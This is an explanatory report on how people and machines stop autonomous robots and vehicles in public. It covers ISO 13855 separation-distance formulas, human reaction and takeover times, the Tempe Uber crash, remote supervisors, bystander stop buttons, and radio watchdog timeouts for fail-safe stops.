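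The calculation assumes a constant human delay, but in their own experiment people noticed faster movement sooner. Nine men hit a palm button whenever a robot arm moving back and forth went past its target. The arm overran by an average of 6 cm at 15 cm/s and 10.9 cm at 45 cm/s. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because the men reacted in about 250 milliseconds instead of 400. A table based on a constant delay may therefore be too strict for fast machines compared with slow ones. It is doubtful how far this holds on a street, since the men knew what fault to expect and had already practised stopping it.

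### The separation distance in ISO 13855

Factories use a related calculation to decide how far from a machine to put a light curtain, a laser scanner or another device that stops it when somebody approaches. The method goes back to the European standard EN 999 of 1998. Its successor is ISO 13855, whose third edition appeared on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview published by a maker of safety sensors. The basic formula in the new edition is

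S = K × T + D_DS + Z

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines the separation distance S as the minimum distance between the point where the protective device reacts and the hazard zone. This distance ensures that the dangerous movement ends before any part of the body can reach the hazard zone.

K is the person's approach speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the two permitted values, 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the higher value gives a distance S of more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but may not go below 500 mm. S may never be less than 100 mm.

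T is the time from when the device reacts until the machine reaches the intended reduction in risk, usually standstill. It is shorter than the stopping time in the earlier sections, also called T, because it excludes human delay. A designer who measures T has to use the longest of ten measurements. One who calculates it adds the response time of the safety controls, the time the machine needs to stop and a tolerance.

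D_DS, the reaching distance, is how far a hand or arm can travel past the device before the device reacts. It depends on how small an object the device can detect, so a scanner that can miss an arm has to be farther from the machine than one that detects a forearm.

Z covers all other factors that could reduce the distance, such as measurement errors and misleading reflections. For vehicles, these factors can include brakes that weaken with use and a lack of ground clearance.

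DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives an example of a factory robot with a camera system above it. A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, and the system takes 0.3 seconds to stop the robot. The example compares two cameras, one that can detect objects 55 mm across and one that can only detect objects at least 70 mm across.

| Part of the formula | Detects 55 mm | Detects 70 mm |
|---|---|---|
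| K × T | 480 mm | 480 mm |
| D_DS | 388 mm | 850 mm |
| Z | 105 mm | 120 mm |
| S | 973 mm | 1,450 mm |

The coarser camera adds almost half a metre because the standard then requires an allowance for a whole outstretched arm instead of a forearm. In both columns, the distance a person walks while the robot stops is about half of the total or less. The stopping-distance formula at the start of this section has no terms equivalent to D_DS or Z, so its results are lower limits for a real machine.

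The basic formula has no term for the machine's own travel, which suits the equipment it was written for. A press or a saw is bolted to the floor, so only the person can close the gap. The formula also works for a robot arm, because the designer draws the hazard zone around everything the arm can reach and adds S outside it. In DGUV's example, the zone is a cylinder with the robot at its centre, and the arm can move anywhere inside it without bringing the edge of the zone closer to the person.

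A delivery robot takes its hazard zone along with it. Drawing a fixed zone around everywhere it might go would mean closing the pavement.

### When the machine and the person both move

The 2024 edition includes a calculation for such cases, which it calls a dynamic separation distance. When the direction from which the person will come is unknown, the formula gains a term for the distance the machine travels, S_M:

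S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z

Pilz also gives the formula for S_M. For a machine that is moving at a steady speed v when the device reacts, it comes to vT minus half the deceleration times the square of the braking time. A further term covers a machine that is still speeding up while its controls respond. At steady speed, T is the control delay plus v/a, the braking time is v/a, and S_M reduces to

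S_M = v × t_control + v²/(2a)

This is the stopping-distance formula without the person's delay. Together, the two calculations give how far the machine travels before it stops and how far the person moves in that time. On a pavement, the gap between the machine and the person has to be large enough for both distances.

For the pavement robot in the first table, a stop triggered by sensors takes 0.95 seconds. The robot covers 0.9 m in that time, and a person walking towards it covers 1.5 m. The sensors must therefore detect the person at least 2.4 m away, before any allowance for measurement errors or reaching. A designer who used the basic formula would get 1.5 m, and one who counted only the robot's stopping distance would get 0.9 m.

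ISO 13855 does not apply this formula to a person pressing an emergency stop, but the arithmetic is the same. If someone takes 1.5 seconds to press the button, the whole stop takes 2.45 seconds. In that time the robot travels 3.1 m and a person walking towards it covers 3.9 m, so the free distance between them has to be 7 m. The car travels 36 m before it stops, and a pedestrian walking towards it adds only about 6 m.

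Robot arms that share a workspace with people need the same kind of calculation. *Safe physical HRI* defines the separation distance as the sum of how far the person moves, how far the robot moves while reacting and braking, and allowances for errors in locating the person and the robot. For the arm with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, the person's movement alone accounts for 0.85 m (1.6 m/s × 0.53 s).

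The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the least reliable part of the calculation when it is applied to a street instead of a factory. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. The toddler at the Stanford Shopping Center would be excluded by both age and movement. An older child running towards the pavement robot at 3 m/s would cover almost 2.9 m during a sensor-triggered stop, so the sensors would have to detect the child about 3.7 m away. If a person had to press a button instead, the danger would have to be visible when the child was still 10.5 m from the robot.

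## The people expected to press the stop

Few people beside a robot in a public place are ready to press the stop within the 1.5 seconds assumed in the calculations above. An attendant at a robot show might be. A supervisor in another city can stop the robot but has a poor view of what is happening around it, and passers-by who can see the danger often have no stop control.

| Person | Can see | Knows | Control within reach | Reasons to hesitate |
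|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant | The machine and the people around it | What the machine should do next | Stop button, remote control or brake pedal | Spoiling a show or a test for nothing |
| Remote supervisor | Camera pictures, often only after the machine asks for help | The machine's status, little about the street | A few commands over a network | An unclear picture, other machines waiting |
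| Bystander | The danger itself, from close by | Usually nothing about the machine | A marked button, if there is one | Doubts about permission, cost and consequences |
| Police officer or firefighter | The whole emergency | The emergency, seldom the machine | Hand signals, a telephone number, force | Not knowing whether the machine will move again |

### Noticing, deciding and reaching

Helander and colleagues divide a person's reaction to a dangerous robot into three stages: perceiving the movement, deciding whether to stop it and moving a hand to the button. The hand movement is very quick if the person is already holding the control. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed twelve men who held a control unit and watched a robot arm that sometimes moved erratically. On average, they took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds to reach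 and press the button, depending on its size and position. The timer started when a man lifted his fingers from a touch pad, so these times exclude noticing the fault and deciding to press the button.

For the decision, Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes choices that people make on uncertain evidence. Someone watching a robot can make two mistakes: missing a dangerous movement or stopping a harmless one. In the theory's standard form, the best moment to press is when the evidence reaches the threshold

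β = (1 − p)/p × (V_run + C_false)/(V_stop + C_miss)

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous. C_false and C_miss are the costs of the two mistakes, V_run is the value of letting a safe machine carry on, and V_stop is the value of stopping a dangerous one. β is a likelihood ratio. What the person sees has to be β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a harmless one.

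If one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and the costs and values for dangerous movements add up to 100 times those for safe ones, β is about 10. If an employer's complaints about every needless stop double the numerator of the second fraction, β rises to 20, and the attendant waits for clearer signs of danger while the machine keeps moving. Helander and colleagues warn of this effect in factories, where pressure to "keep the line moving" can set the threshold too high.

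Reaction-time experiments mostly don't measure this part of the delay, because the subjects know they are there to press and a false alarm has no consequences for them. Even people with training and a clear duty to act may not do so. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study which found that pilots break off and go around in only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it.

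### The attendant

In the dance workshops that *Somatic Safety* describes, two team members had the job of watching the dancers and the robot arms, each with an emergency stop button. During one improvisation in February 2024, a dancer crouched beneath an arm, which swung down and lightly touched the dancer's back. A team member holding a button tensed her shoulders and hovered her hand over it, but did not press it. She said afterwards that she had thought the risk was a deliberate part of the dance. She was uncomfortable, but asked herself, "should I make the decision to shut it down?"

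The stop of about two seconds described earlier happened at the same workshop. The team had replayed a recorded movement on the wrong arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions. People in the room grew uneasy over about ten seconds. The man at the software controls stood up, and the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the button operator, but nobody spoke. When the operator pressed the button, the power went off with a loud clunk, yet she remembered thinking she had not pressed it properly.

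Two moments from an artistic project cannot show how common such hesitation is. But the button holders had no other task, a clear view and a hand near the control, which are better conditions than many robot shows can offer. The paper suggests practising with the button in advance, and the team also discussed whether a robot expert or a dance expert should hold it. Agreeing beforehand on which events call for a stop would probably also help. For example, an attendant who has to stop the robot after any unplanned contact doesn't need to work out what the dancer intended.

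### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of how fast people intervene come from cars that drive themselves and then hand control back. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

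The best-known meta-analysis, by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, covers 129 studies. Across its 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. If takeover took 2.72 seconds instead of 1.5, the driverless car in the stopping-distance example would travel another 16 m before it stopped. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, probably because many of the drivers were testers whose job was to watch the road.

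The average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest people, because a few take much longer than that. People take over faster when the situation is urgent and tend to take longer when they are doing another task, especially a mentally demanding one. The evidence on age is mixed. Liang and colleagues also found that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators, where researchers do much of this work.

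All of these times start when the car asks the driver to take over. An attendant beside a dancing robot gets no request and has to notice the fault first, so their delay may be longer. A request can also leave less time than almost any driver needs to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes when they reached the limits of their automation. One issued its request about 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other about 0.47 seconds before.

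Taking over does not end the danger at once either. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with driver assistance that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had been in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

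Some of that decline is expected because people take over when a situation is getting worse, and the data cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Still, the decline suggests that a stop button has an advantage over a driver taking control, because it starts a braking sequence that engineers chose in advance and nobody has to judge how hard to brake.

### Long hours of watching

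Reaction times also depend on the person paying attention. When signals are rare, performance drops mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after half an hour of a monotonous task. If most of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes, relieving an attendant every two hours does little to prevent it.

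Reliable machines make the problem worse. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours come to underestimate the chance of an error. In terms of signal detection theory, they assume a very low probability of error, so they wait for stronger evidence that one has occurred. Their estimate may be right on average, but that doesn't help someone standing in front of the machine when it fails.

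Hold-to-run controls and dead-man pedals, which a driver has to keep working to show that they are awake, can detect someone who has collapsed or let go but not someone who is thinking about something else. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that train drivers can learn to operate such devices automatically while their awareness of the situation declines.

### The crash in Tempe

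On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

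| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The system classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and fails to predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises a dangerous situation but holds back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds and the car begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |
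| After impact | The operator brakes |

Uber had added the one-second pause because its system produced false alarms, and braking hard for a nonexistent obstacle could itself cause a crash. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no warning sounded until the second was over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision by then, the system slowed the car only gradually and left emergency braking to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

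The operator had a television programme streaming on her phone and looked down for much of the trip, including most of the last seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to address their growing complacency. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

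The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an alert operator to respond, so the operator's only real chance was to spot Herzberg without it. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and would have needed about 4.5 seconds to stop, given the delays and braking assumed for the driverless car above. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, although a person might not have seen her that early in the dark. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

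Uber's design required the operator to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving and gave her almost no warning when she had to intervene. According to the attention research, this arrangement will eventually fail even if operators don't use their phones.

### The remote supervisor

A supervisor sees what the machine's cameras show, often only after the machine has requested help, so they are badly placed to deal with a danger the machine has failed to recognise. In Tempe, Uber's system did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and a request for help then would have come too late for a supervisor to act.

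Companies assign many vehicles to each supervisor. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reported that Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, although not all the cars are on the road at once.

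Three seconds is quick for answering a question about a blocked lane but slow for an emergency stop, because the supervisor still has to understand the picture and choose a command. If that takes as long as the average takeover in a car, the total comes to 5.7 seconds. A car travelling at 48 km/h would cover about 76 m before it started to brake.

A supervisor may also be busy with another machine. Cruise said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Suppose one person looks after 20 such cars and each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. When one car calls, the chance that at least one of the other 19 also needs help is 1 − 0.97¹⁹, or about 44%. Companies make waiting much rarer by letting a team share the calls, but this works only while the calls are independent.

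On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first sent a supervisor a request for confirmation. The company said that a surge of requests delayed the answers, and some cars stood still in traffic while they waited. A storm, a flood or a software fault could likewise affect hundreds of machines at once. A company should therefore base its number of supervisors on the worst hour it expects, which an average ratio of machines to supervisors does not show.

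The supervisor also sees the scene slightly late. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot remotely became slower and less accurate once the delay reached 200 to 300 milliseconds. Delay affects a stop less than continuous steering because a stop needs only one command. But with a 300-millisecond delay, a car travelling at 48 km/h is 4 m ahead of where the supervisor sees it.

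A supervisor has good reasons to hesitate, too. The cameras may not show what is directly under the machine or how fast traffic is approaching from behind. Stopping a car on a motorway or a delivery robot on a tram track could make things worse. Supervisors are more useful after the first few seconds, when they can keep a machine from setting off again, move it out of the way or call for help.

### The bystander

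Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck. Braddish's *Escalator accident* reports that more than a dozen commuters walked past and that one man appears to have watched briefly before turning away. The first emergency call came about 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

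In more than twenty minutes, none of the people who passed pressed the marked stop button beside them. Two of them pulled at McCluskey for a moment before moving on, so indifference does not fully explain this. They probably either did not notice the button or did not think it was for them to use. Perez contrasts the case with a study of public conflicts caught on camera in several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. However, bystanders can intervene in a conflict without knowing about a stop button.

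The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then started a campaign to remind riders that anyone may press the red "STOP" button at the top or bottom of an escalator. In June, passers-by stopped another escalator after it caught someone's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). At the end of July, the escalator at Davis station caught a second rider. This time somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that the person standing just ahead pressed it and that the rider injured a hand.

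The campaign may have made the difference, but three accidents are too few to tell. News of McCluskey's death will also have taught many people about the button, and the July rider had somebody a few steps away who saw the fall. Strangers had also used such buttons before. CBS News reported that a passenger found and pressed the emergency stop when an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station threw people on top of one another in 2021.

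After the July accident, the authority publicly praised the rider who had pressed the button, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). This praise may matter as much as the authority's posters, because people who expect thanks rather than a bill have less reason to wait. A robot company could also reduce hesitation by printing on the machine that anyone may stop it and that nobody will have to pay for an honest mistake.

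A robot is harder for a bystander to stop than an escalator. An escalator stays in one place, its buttons are at the top and bottom, and stopping it is usually safe. The Cambridge fire service can therefore advise riders to note where the buttons are before they step on. A pedestrian cannot do that before a robot comes round a corner. The button may be on the far side or at a different height from the button on another robot, and the pedestrian has to reach towards a moving machine to press it.

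### Should anyone be able to press it?

The case for a public button is that the nearest person is often the only one who can act in time. No attendant walks behind a delivery robot, and a supervisor may learn of a collision only from a complaint. People can also press a button on the machine without a phone number, an app or a network connection. But the person pressing it knows little about the machine and may press it for fun, out of anger or by mistake.

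Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The fear was reasonable, since an escalator's emergency stop is abrupt, whereas in an ordinary stop Washington's escalators slowed over up to 60 inches (about 1.5 m). London lets anyone use the buttons but threatens a fine for using them without reasonable cause.

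Gentler braking would reduce the harm from a prank, but the machine would also take longer to stop when someone's sleeve is caught. This conflict is small for a wheeled robot at walking pace. The robot in the earlier calculation needs only about half a metre to brake, and it carries no passengers who could fall. A driverless car or bus has passengers on board and traffic behind it, so a prankster who can stop one from outside at full speed could cause the injuries that the button is meant to prevent.

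People may also press a stop button because a robot makes them uneasy. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated volunteers at 0.4 m/s. The volunteers pressed a mouse button to stop the robot when it came as close as they found comfortable. They stopped it 31 to 36 cm farther away when its arms were stretched fully forward than when they were down. The estimated distance at which one person in five would have stopped the robot ranged from 0.88 m to 1.47 m, depending on its arm posture.

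Robots on narrow pavements routinely pass closer than that. The volunteers had instructions to press, sat directly in the robot's path and faced no consequences for pressing. They were also mostly young people from a university community, so the result doesn't mean that a fifth of pedestrians would stop a robot. But the experiment does show that people may stop a robot that is doing nothing dangerous, and that designers can make such stops rarer by keeping its arms down near people.

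For the operator, the main cost of a needless stop is usually the reset. Suppose a robot passes 2,000 people a day and one of them presses the button as a joke. If an employee has to travel to the robot to reset it, the operator pays for a daily trip and loses perhaps an hour of work. That gives a company a motive to make the button small or leave it out, even if no false alarm hurts anybody. A stationary robot is also easier to rob or damage, and it may block a wheelchair user's way.

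The argument about pranks is weaker for delivery robots than it looks, because anyone can already trigger a robot's sensors and halt it by standing in front of it. An emergency stop button would add little to what a prankster can do, but it would greatly help someone whose foot is under a wheel after the sensors have failed to prevent contact. A prankster could cause a longer delay with the button, however, since the robot would stay stopped until it was reset instead of moving on once the person stepped aside.

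Railways use a compromise in which a passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and the control room check it and coordinate the stop, since passengers may be harder to help in a tunnel than at a platform. On a driverless bus, a passenger's button could similarly start a controlled stop at the next safe place while a supervisor looks at the cameras. A pavement robot should stop before anyone checks the alarm, because a person pinned against a wall cannot wait for a control room to answer. If the alarm was false, the check can still shorten the delay before an employee resets the robot.

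Wheeled robots that move at walking pace should therefore have a conspicuous stop button that anyone can use. So should robots that perform in front of a crowd, provided that they can stop without falling over. For cars and buses, there is a stronger case for keeping the immediate stop inside the vehicle or limiting it to trained people. Letting anyone press the button also makes it harder to establish who caused an injury. In 1997, a Maryland court declined to presume that a department store was at fault when its escalator stopped suddenly and a customer fell, because any other customer could have pressed the stop button. If a robot recorded the time of each press and the pictures from its cameras, it would be easier to find out who pressed the button.

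### Police officers and firefighters

Emergency crews rarely arrive in time to prevent the first collision. They encounter autonomous machines later, when one drives into a closed street, blocks an ambulance or has stopped over an injured person. Crews have authority and are used to acting fast, but they often lack a control that works on the machine in front of them.

In January 2023, a Cruise driverless car approached hoses that firefighters were using at a fire in San Francisco. The city's transport agencies told state regulators that the crew could not stop the car until they had smashed one of its front windows. A firefighter who has to stand in front of a car to hold it back cannot fight the fire at the same time. By August of that year, the fire department had recorded more than 50 cases in which driverless cars had got in its way.

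A stranded car can be easier to move if it still has a steering wheel and pedals. When a Waymo car stalled on the route of Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade in San Francisco in September 2024, a police officer got in and drove it away. That will not work with vehicles that have no manual controls, or with a delivery robot whose wheels lock when it stops.

Waymo has a telephone line, staffed around the clock, that police and fire crews can call for help stopping, unlocking or moving a car. California requires operators of driverless cars to provide such a contact. An employee on the line can confirm that the car will stay where it is before anyone reaches underneath it. But the crew has to find the number, get through and explain which car they mean, perhaps over the noise of a running pump. During a power cut or a large fire, many crews may be calling at once.

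A company can also tell crews how to disable its machine by force. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes the instructions that Satyress, a Californian company, published for its four-legged rescue robot, ThreeHalves. Piercing the robot's shared air reservoirs stops it moving, and its brakes and locking pins hold it still after a failure. ThreeHalves is not autonomous, but the same approach would apply to machines that are. It suits firefighters, who carry tools and train with them, better than pedestrians, who would have to attack a machine fitted with a chainsaw.

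A guide for emergency crews should state whether the machine can roll, fall or restart after each way of stopping it. At Lac-Mégantic, the firefighters followed the railway's instructions, and the train still rolled away. Crews in a large city may meet machines from half a dozen companies, so a control of the same shape in the same place on every machine would help them more than a good manual from each company.

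## How the stop command reaches the motors

After someone presses a stop control, the machine keeps moving until the command reaches its motors. The stopping distances calculated earlier allow a total of 0.2 seconds for the command to arrive and the machine to react. A button on the machine is well within that limit, and a good radio remote usually is too. A command from a phone app or a control centre in another city may take longer or never arrive.

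| Route | What the command passes through | What can delay, lose or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the machine | A wire and a power switch | A stuck contact, damaged wires |
| Radio remote | Transmitter, radio link, receiver, power switch | Walls, distance, interference, a flat battery |
| Phone app | Phone, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, usually the robot's main computer | A locked screen, a lost connection, a busy network |
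| Control centre | Supervisor's computer, internet, mobile network, the machine's main computer | Network delay, dead spots, software that rejects the command |

### A button on the machine

In a well-designed wired stop, a small current flows through the button whenever the machine is allowed to run. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and the loss of current opens a switch that cuts power to the motors or starts a controlled stop. A torn cable or a loose plug also breaks the circuit, so the machine stops. Engineers call this design fail-safe. If current flowed only while somebody pressed the button, a broken wire could go unnoticed until an emergency.

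Some faults, such as welded contacts or two damaged wires touching, still keep the current flowing after someone presses the button. Designers of high-risk machines therefore run two separate circuits through the button. If only one opens, the controller still stops the machine and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.

The reliability of a stop button also depends on what it is wired to. On the rescue robot Athena, the buttons on the arm are wired to the electronic switches that supply power to the motors, so the buttons work even if the small computer on the stop board has crashed. Momaro, an older robot described in *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), has a stop switch on its base and a wireless stop, both connected to the microcontrollers that drive its joints. Both bypass the main computer but probably still depend on the microcontrollers' programs.

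### A radio remote and its "all is well" message

A radio link has no current to interrupt, so a fail-safe remote sends a short "all is well" message many times a second until someone presses stop. If the remote transmitted only when someone pressed its button, the machine could not distinguish an unpressed button from a flat battery. On the machine, a timer called a watchdog restarts from zero after each message and triggers a stop if it reaches a set limit, the timeout.

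The draft second edition of IEC 62745, the international standard for wireless machine controls, defines an active stop as one that follows a stop signal from the remote and a passive stop as one that follows the absence of a valid signal. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026. According to Hoist Magazine, the European Union's Machinery Directive requires wireless controls to trigger an automatic stop when correct signals do not arrive.

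The passive stop limits how late a button press can take effect. If the radio link fails just before someone presses stop, the stop signal never arrives, but neither do any more "all is well" messages, so the machine begins to stop within one timeout of the last message it received.

Delayed messages are another risk, because an "all is well" sent before the stop button is pressed could arrive afterwards and keep the machine going. Safety protocols therefore number the messages, limit their age and add a checksum to detect corruption. The draft standard does not allow the machine to start moving by itself when contact returns. The receiver must first get a message that contains no command to move, and the operator must then act deliberately, for instance by releasing the control and pressing it again. Without this rule, a remote with a jammed joystick could set the machine moving as soon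 as the remote came back into range.

### The Athena tests

The handheld sender for Athena's wireless stop uses three radio links at once. It transmits about 20 times a second over Bluetooth and over ESP-NOW, another short-range link, and about 9 times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range link. If the robot receives nothing over any of them for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors. The parts cost less than €90.

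The researchers switched the stop a thousand times in each of five conditions. *Athena* reports the delays between the sender changing state and the robot's power output changing. The last column here adds the distance the robot would travel during the longest delay at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the same speed used for the pavement robot in the earlier calculations.

| Condition | Average delay | Longest delay | Travel in the longest delay |
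|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms | 4 cm |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms | 17 cm |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms | 9 cm |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms | 19 cm |
| Line of sight with LoRa only, 12 m | 249 ms | 268 ms | 40 cm |

The researchers timed how long the power took to come back on after they released the stop, rather than how long it took to go off. They did this because the voltage fades slowly after a cut, which would have blurred the measurement, and because the 300-millisecond cut-off could not affect the time to restore power. The radio delay should be the same either way. In a real stop, the robot would travel farther than the table shows, because the voltage takes time to fade and the robot takes time to brake.

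The pillar did not change the average delay, but it made the longest delay about four times as long as in the open. With all three links working, even the longest delay left some of the 0.2 seconds for the machine to react. LoRa alone took more than 0.2 seconds, but it is still a useful backup because it usually operates on a different frequency from Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, so the same interference is less likely to block it.

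Switching a thousand times is enough to measure typical delays but not to prove high reliability. Even if every attempt succeeds, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Also, none of the five conditions resembled a crowded square with hundreds of phones nearby.

### How long the watchdog should wait

A short timeout stops the machine sooner after the link fails, but it also causes more needless stops, because radio links lose messages all the time. If the link loses a share p of its messages at random, and the timeout is as long as n message intervals, then the number of needless stops per hour is roughly

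3,600 × f × (1 − p) × pⁿ

where f is the number of messages per second. The draft of IEC 62745 assumes that one bit in a thousand arrives wrong unless the manufacturer can prove a better figure. At that rate, about 10% of messages 100 bits long contain an error, and the receiver has to discard them. The table uses this 10% loss and 20 messages a second. The distances are what the machine covers at full speed before the watchdog reacts, and the braking distance comes on top.

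| Timeout | Pavement robot, 1.5 m/s | Car, 13.4 m/s | One needless stop about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.15 m | 1.3 m | 6 seconds |
| 200 ms | 0.30 m | 2.7 m | 9 minutes |
| 300 ms | 0.45 m | 4.0 m | 15 hours |
| 500 ms | 0.75 m | 6.7 m | 18 years |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 13.4 m | Practically never |

By these figures, a 300-millisecond timeout is sensible for a pavement robot and half a second is more than enough, but real losses come in bursts. Every message can fail for a second or more when a bus passes between the sender and the robot, or when the robot turns behind a building. These bursts make needless stops much more frequent than the lower rows of the table indicate, and a longer timeout does less to prevent them.

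A second radio link can help more than a longer timeout. If two links each lose 10% of their messages independently, both lose the same message 1% of the time. With a 200-millisecond timeout, the formula gives one needless stop in about 1,400 hours. That is far better than a single link with a 300-millisecond timeout, and the robot travels 15 cm less before it stops.

Factories use much shorter timeouts. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes portable control panels that send a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds, with watchdogs that typically time out in less than 30 milliseconds and sometimes in less than 10. If messages are 8 milliseconds apart and the timeout is 10 milliseconds, a single lost message stops the machine. That may be tolerable where a worker stands next to the machine and can restart it, but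 a delivery robot with the same timeout would stop too often to be useful.

The right timeout depends on the machine. DGUV Test's *Principles of testing and certification of wireless control equipment* (2020) requires the manufacturer to derive the longest permitted gap from a risk assessment. Testers then measure whether the equipment keeps to it. For cranes, the same principles also require a response to a stop command within 550 milliseconds. A pavement robot would travel 0.83 m in that time.

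A risk assessment for a public place has to count needless stops as a danger too, since a robot may be on a road crossing when its signal drops out. Slowing down first and stopping only if the signal stays lost can ease the conflict between stopping quickly and avoiding needless stops. If the pavement robot halves its speed after 200 milliseconds without a signal and starts braking to a halt after a full second, it travels about 1.2 m in all, compared with 2.1 m if it keeps its full speed until it brakes.

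### A motor controller that kept following its last command

In the summers of 2022 and 2023, researchers sent two rubbish bins on wheels around public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn, for about 20 hours in total. Two hidden researchers steered the robots over Wi-Fi with gamepads, while people in the plazas assumed that the robots were driving themselves. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team considered a physical emergency button impractical on a moving robot and used a hold-to-run button on the gamepad instead.

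In early testing, releasing the button did not always stop the robot. If the robot went out of range just before the stop command arrived, its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. The researchers therefore used a watchdog on the motor controller board, which shuts down the motors after one second without a signal. To prevent this shutdown during normal operation, the control program has to send commands continuously, even if the command is zero speed.

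At 1.5 m/s, a robot would travel 1.5 m in that second, which is a lot on a busy plaza. But without a watchdog, it would keep moving until it hit something, came back into range or was caught.

A watchdog on the motor board detects both a crash of the robot's own computer and a lost Wi-Fi connection. It can still fail if a computer between the handheld control and the motor board keeps repeating the last command after the link is lost, because the repeated signals keep the watchdog's timer from running out. The "all is well" message therefore has to come from the handheld control, and every device in between should pass it on only when it is newly received.

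Bu and colleagues also suggest discarding old commands when communication is slow, because a stop command may otherwise be queued behind them. If ten movement commands are ahead of it and the robot processes 20 a second, the stop takes effect half a second late.

### A phone app

A video from the hot pot restaurant in Cupertino shows one employee holding on to the dancing robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its companion app, according to TechSpot. To stop a robot through an app, a person has to take out the phone, unlock it, open the app, wait for a connection and find the right control. If that takes five seconds, a robot walking at 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 m in that time.

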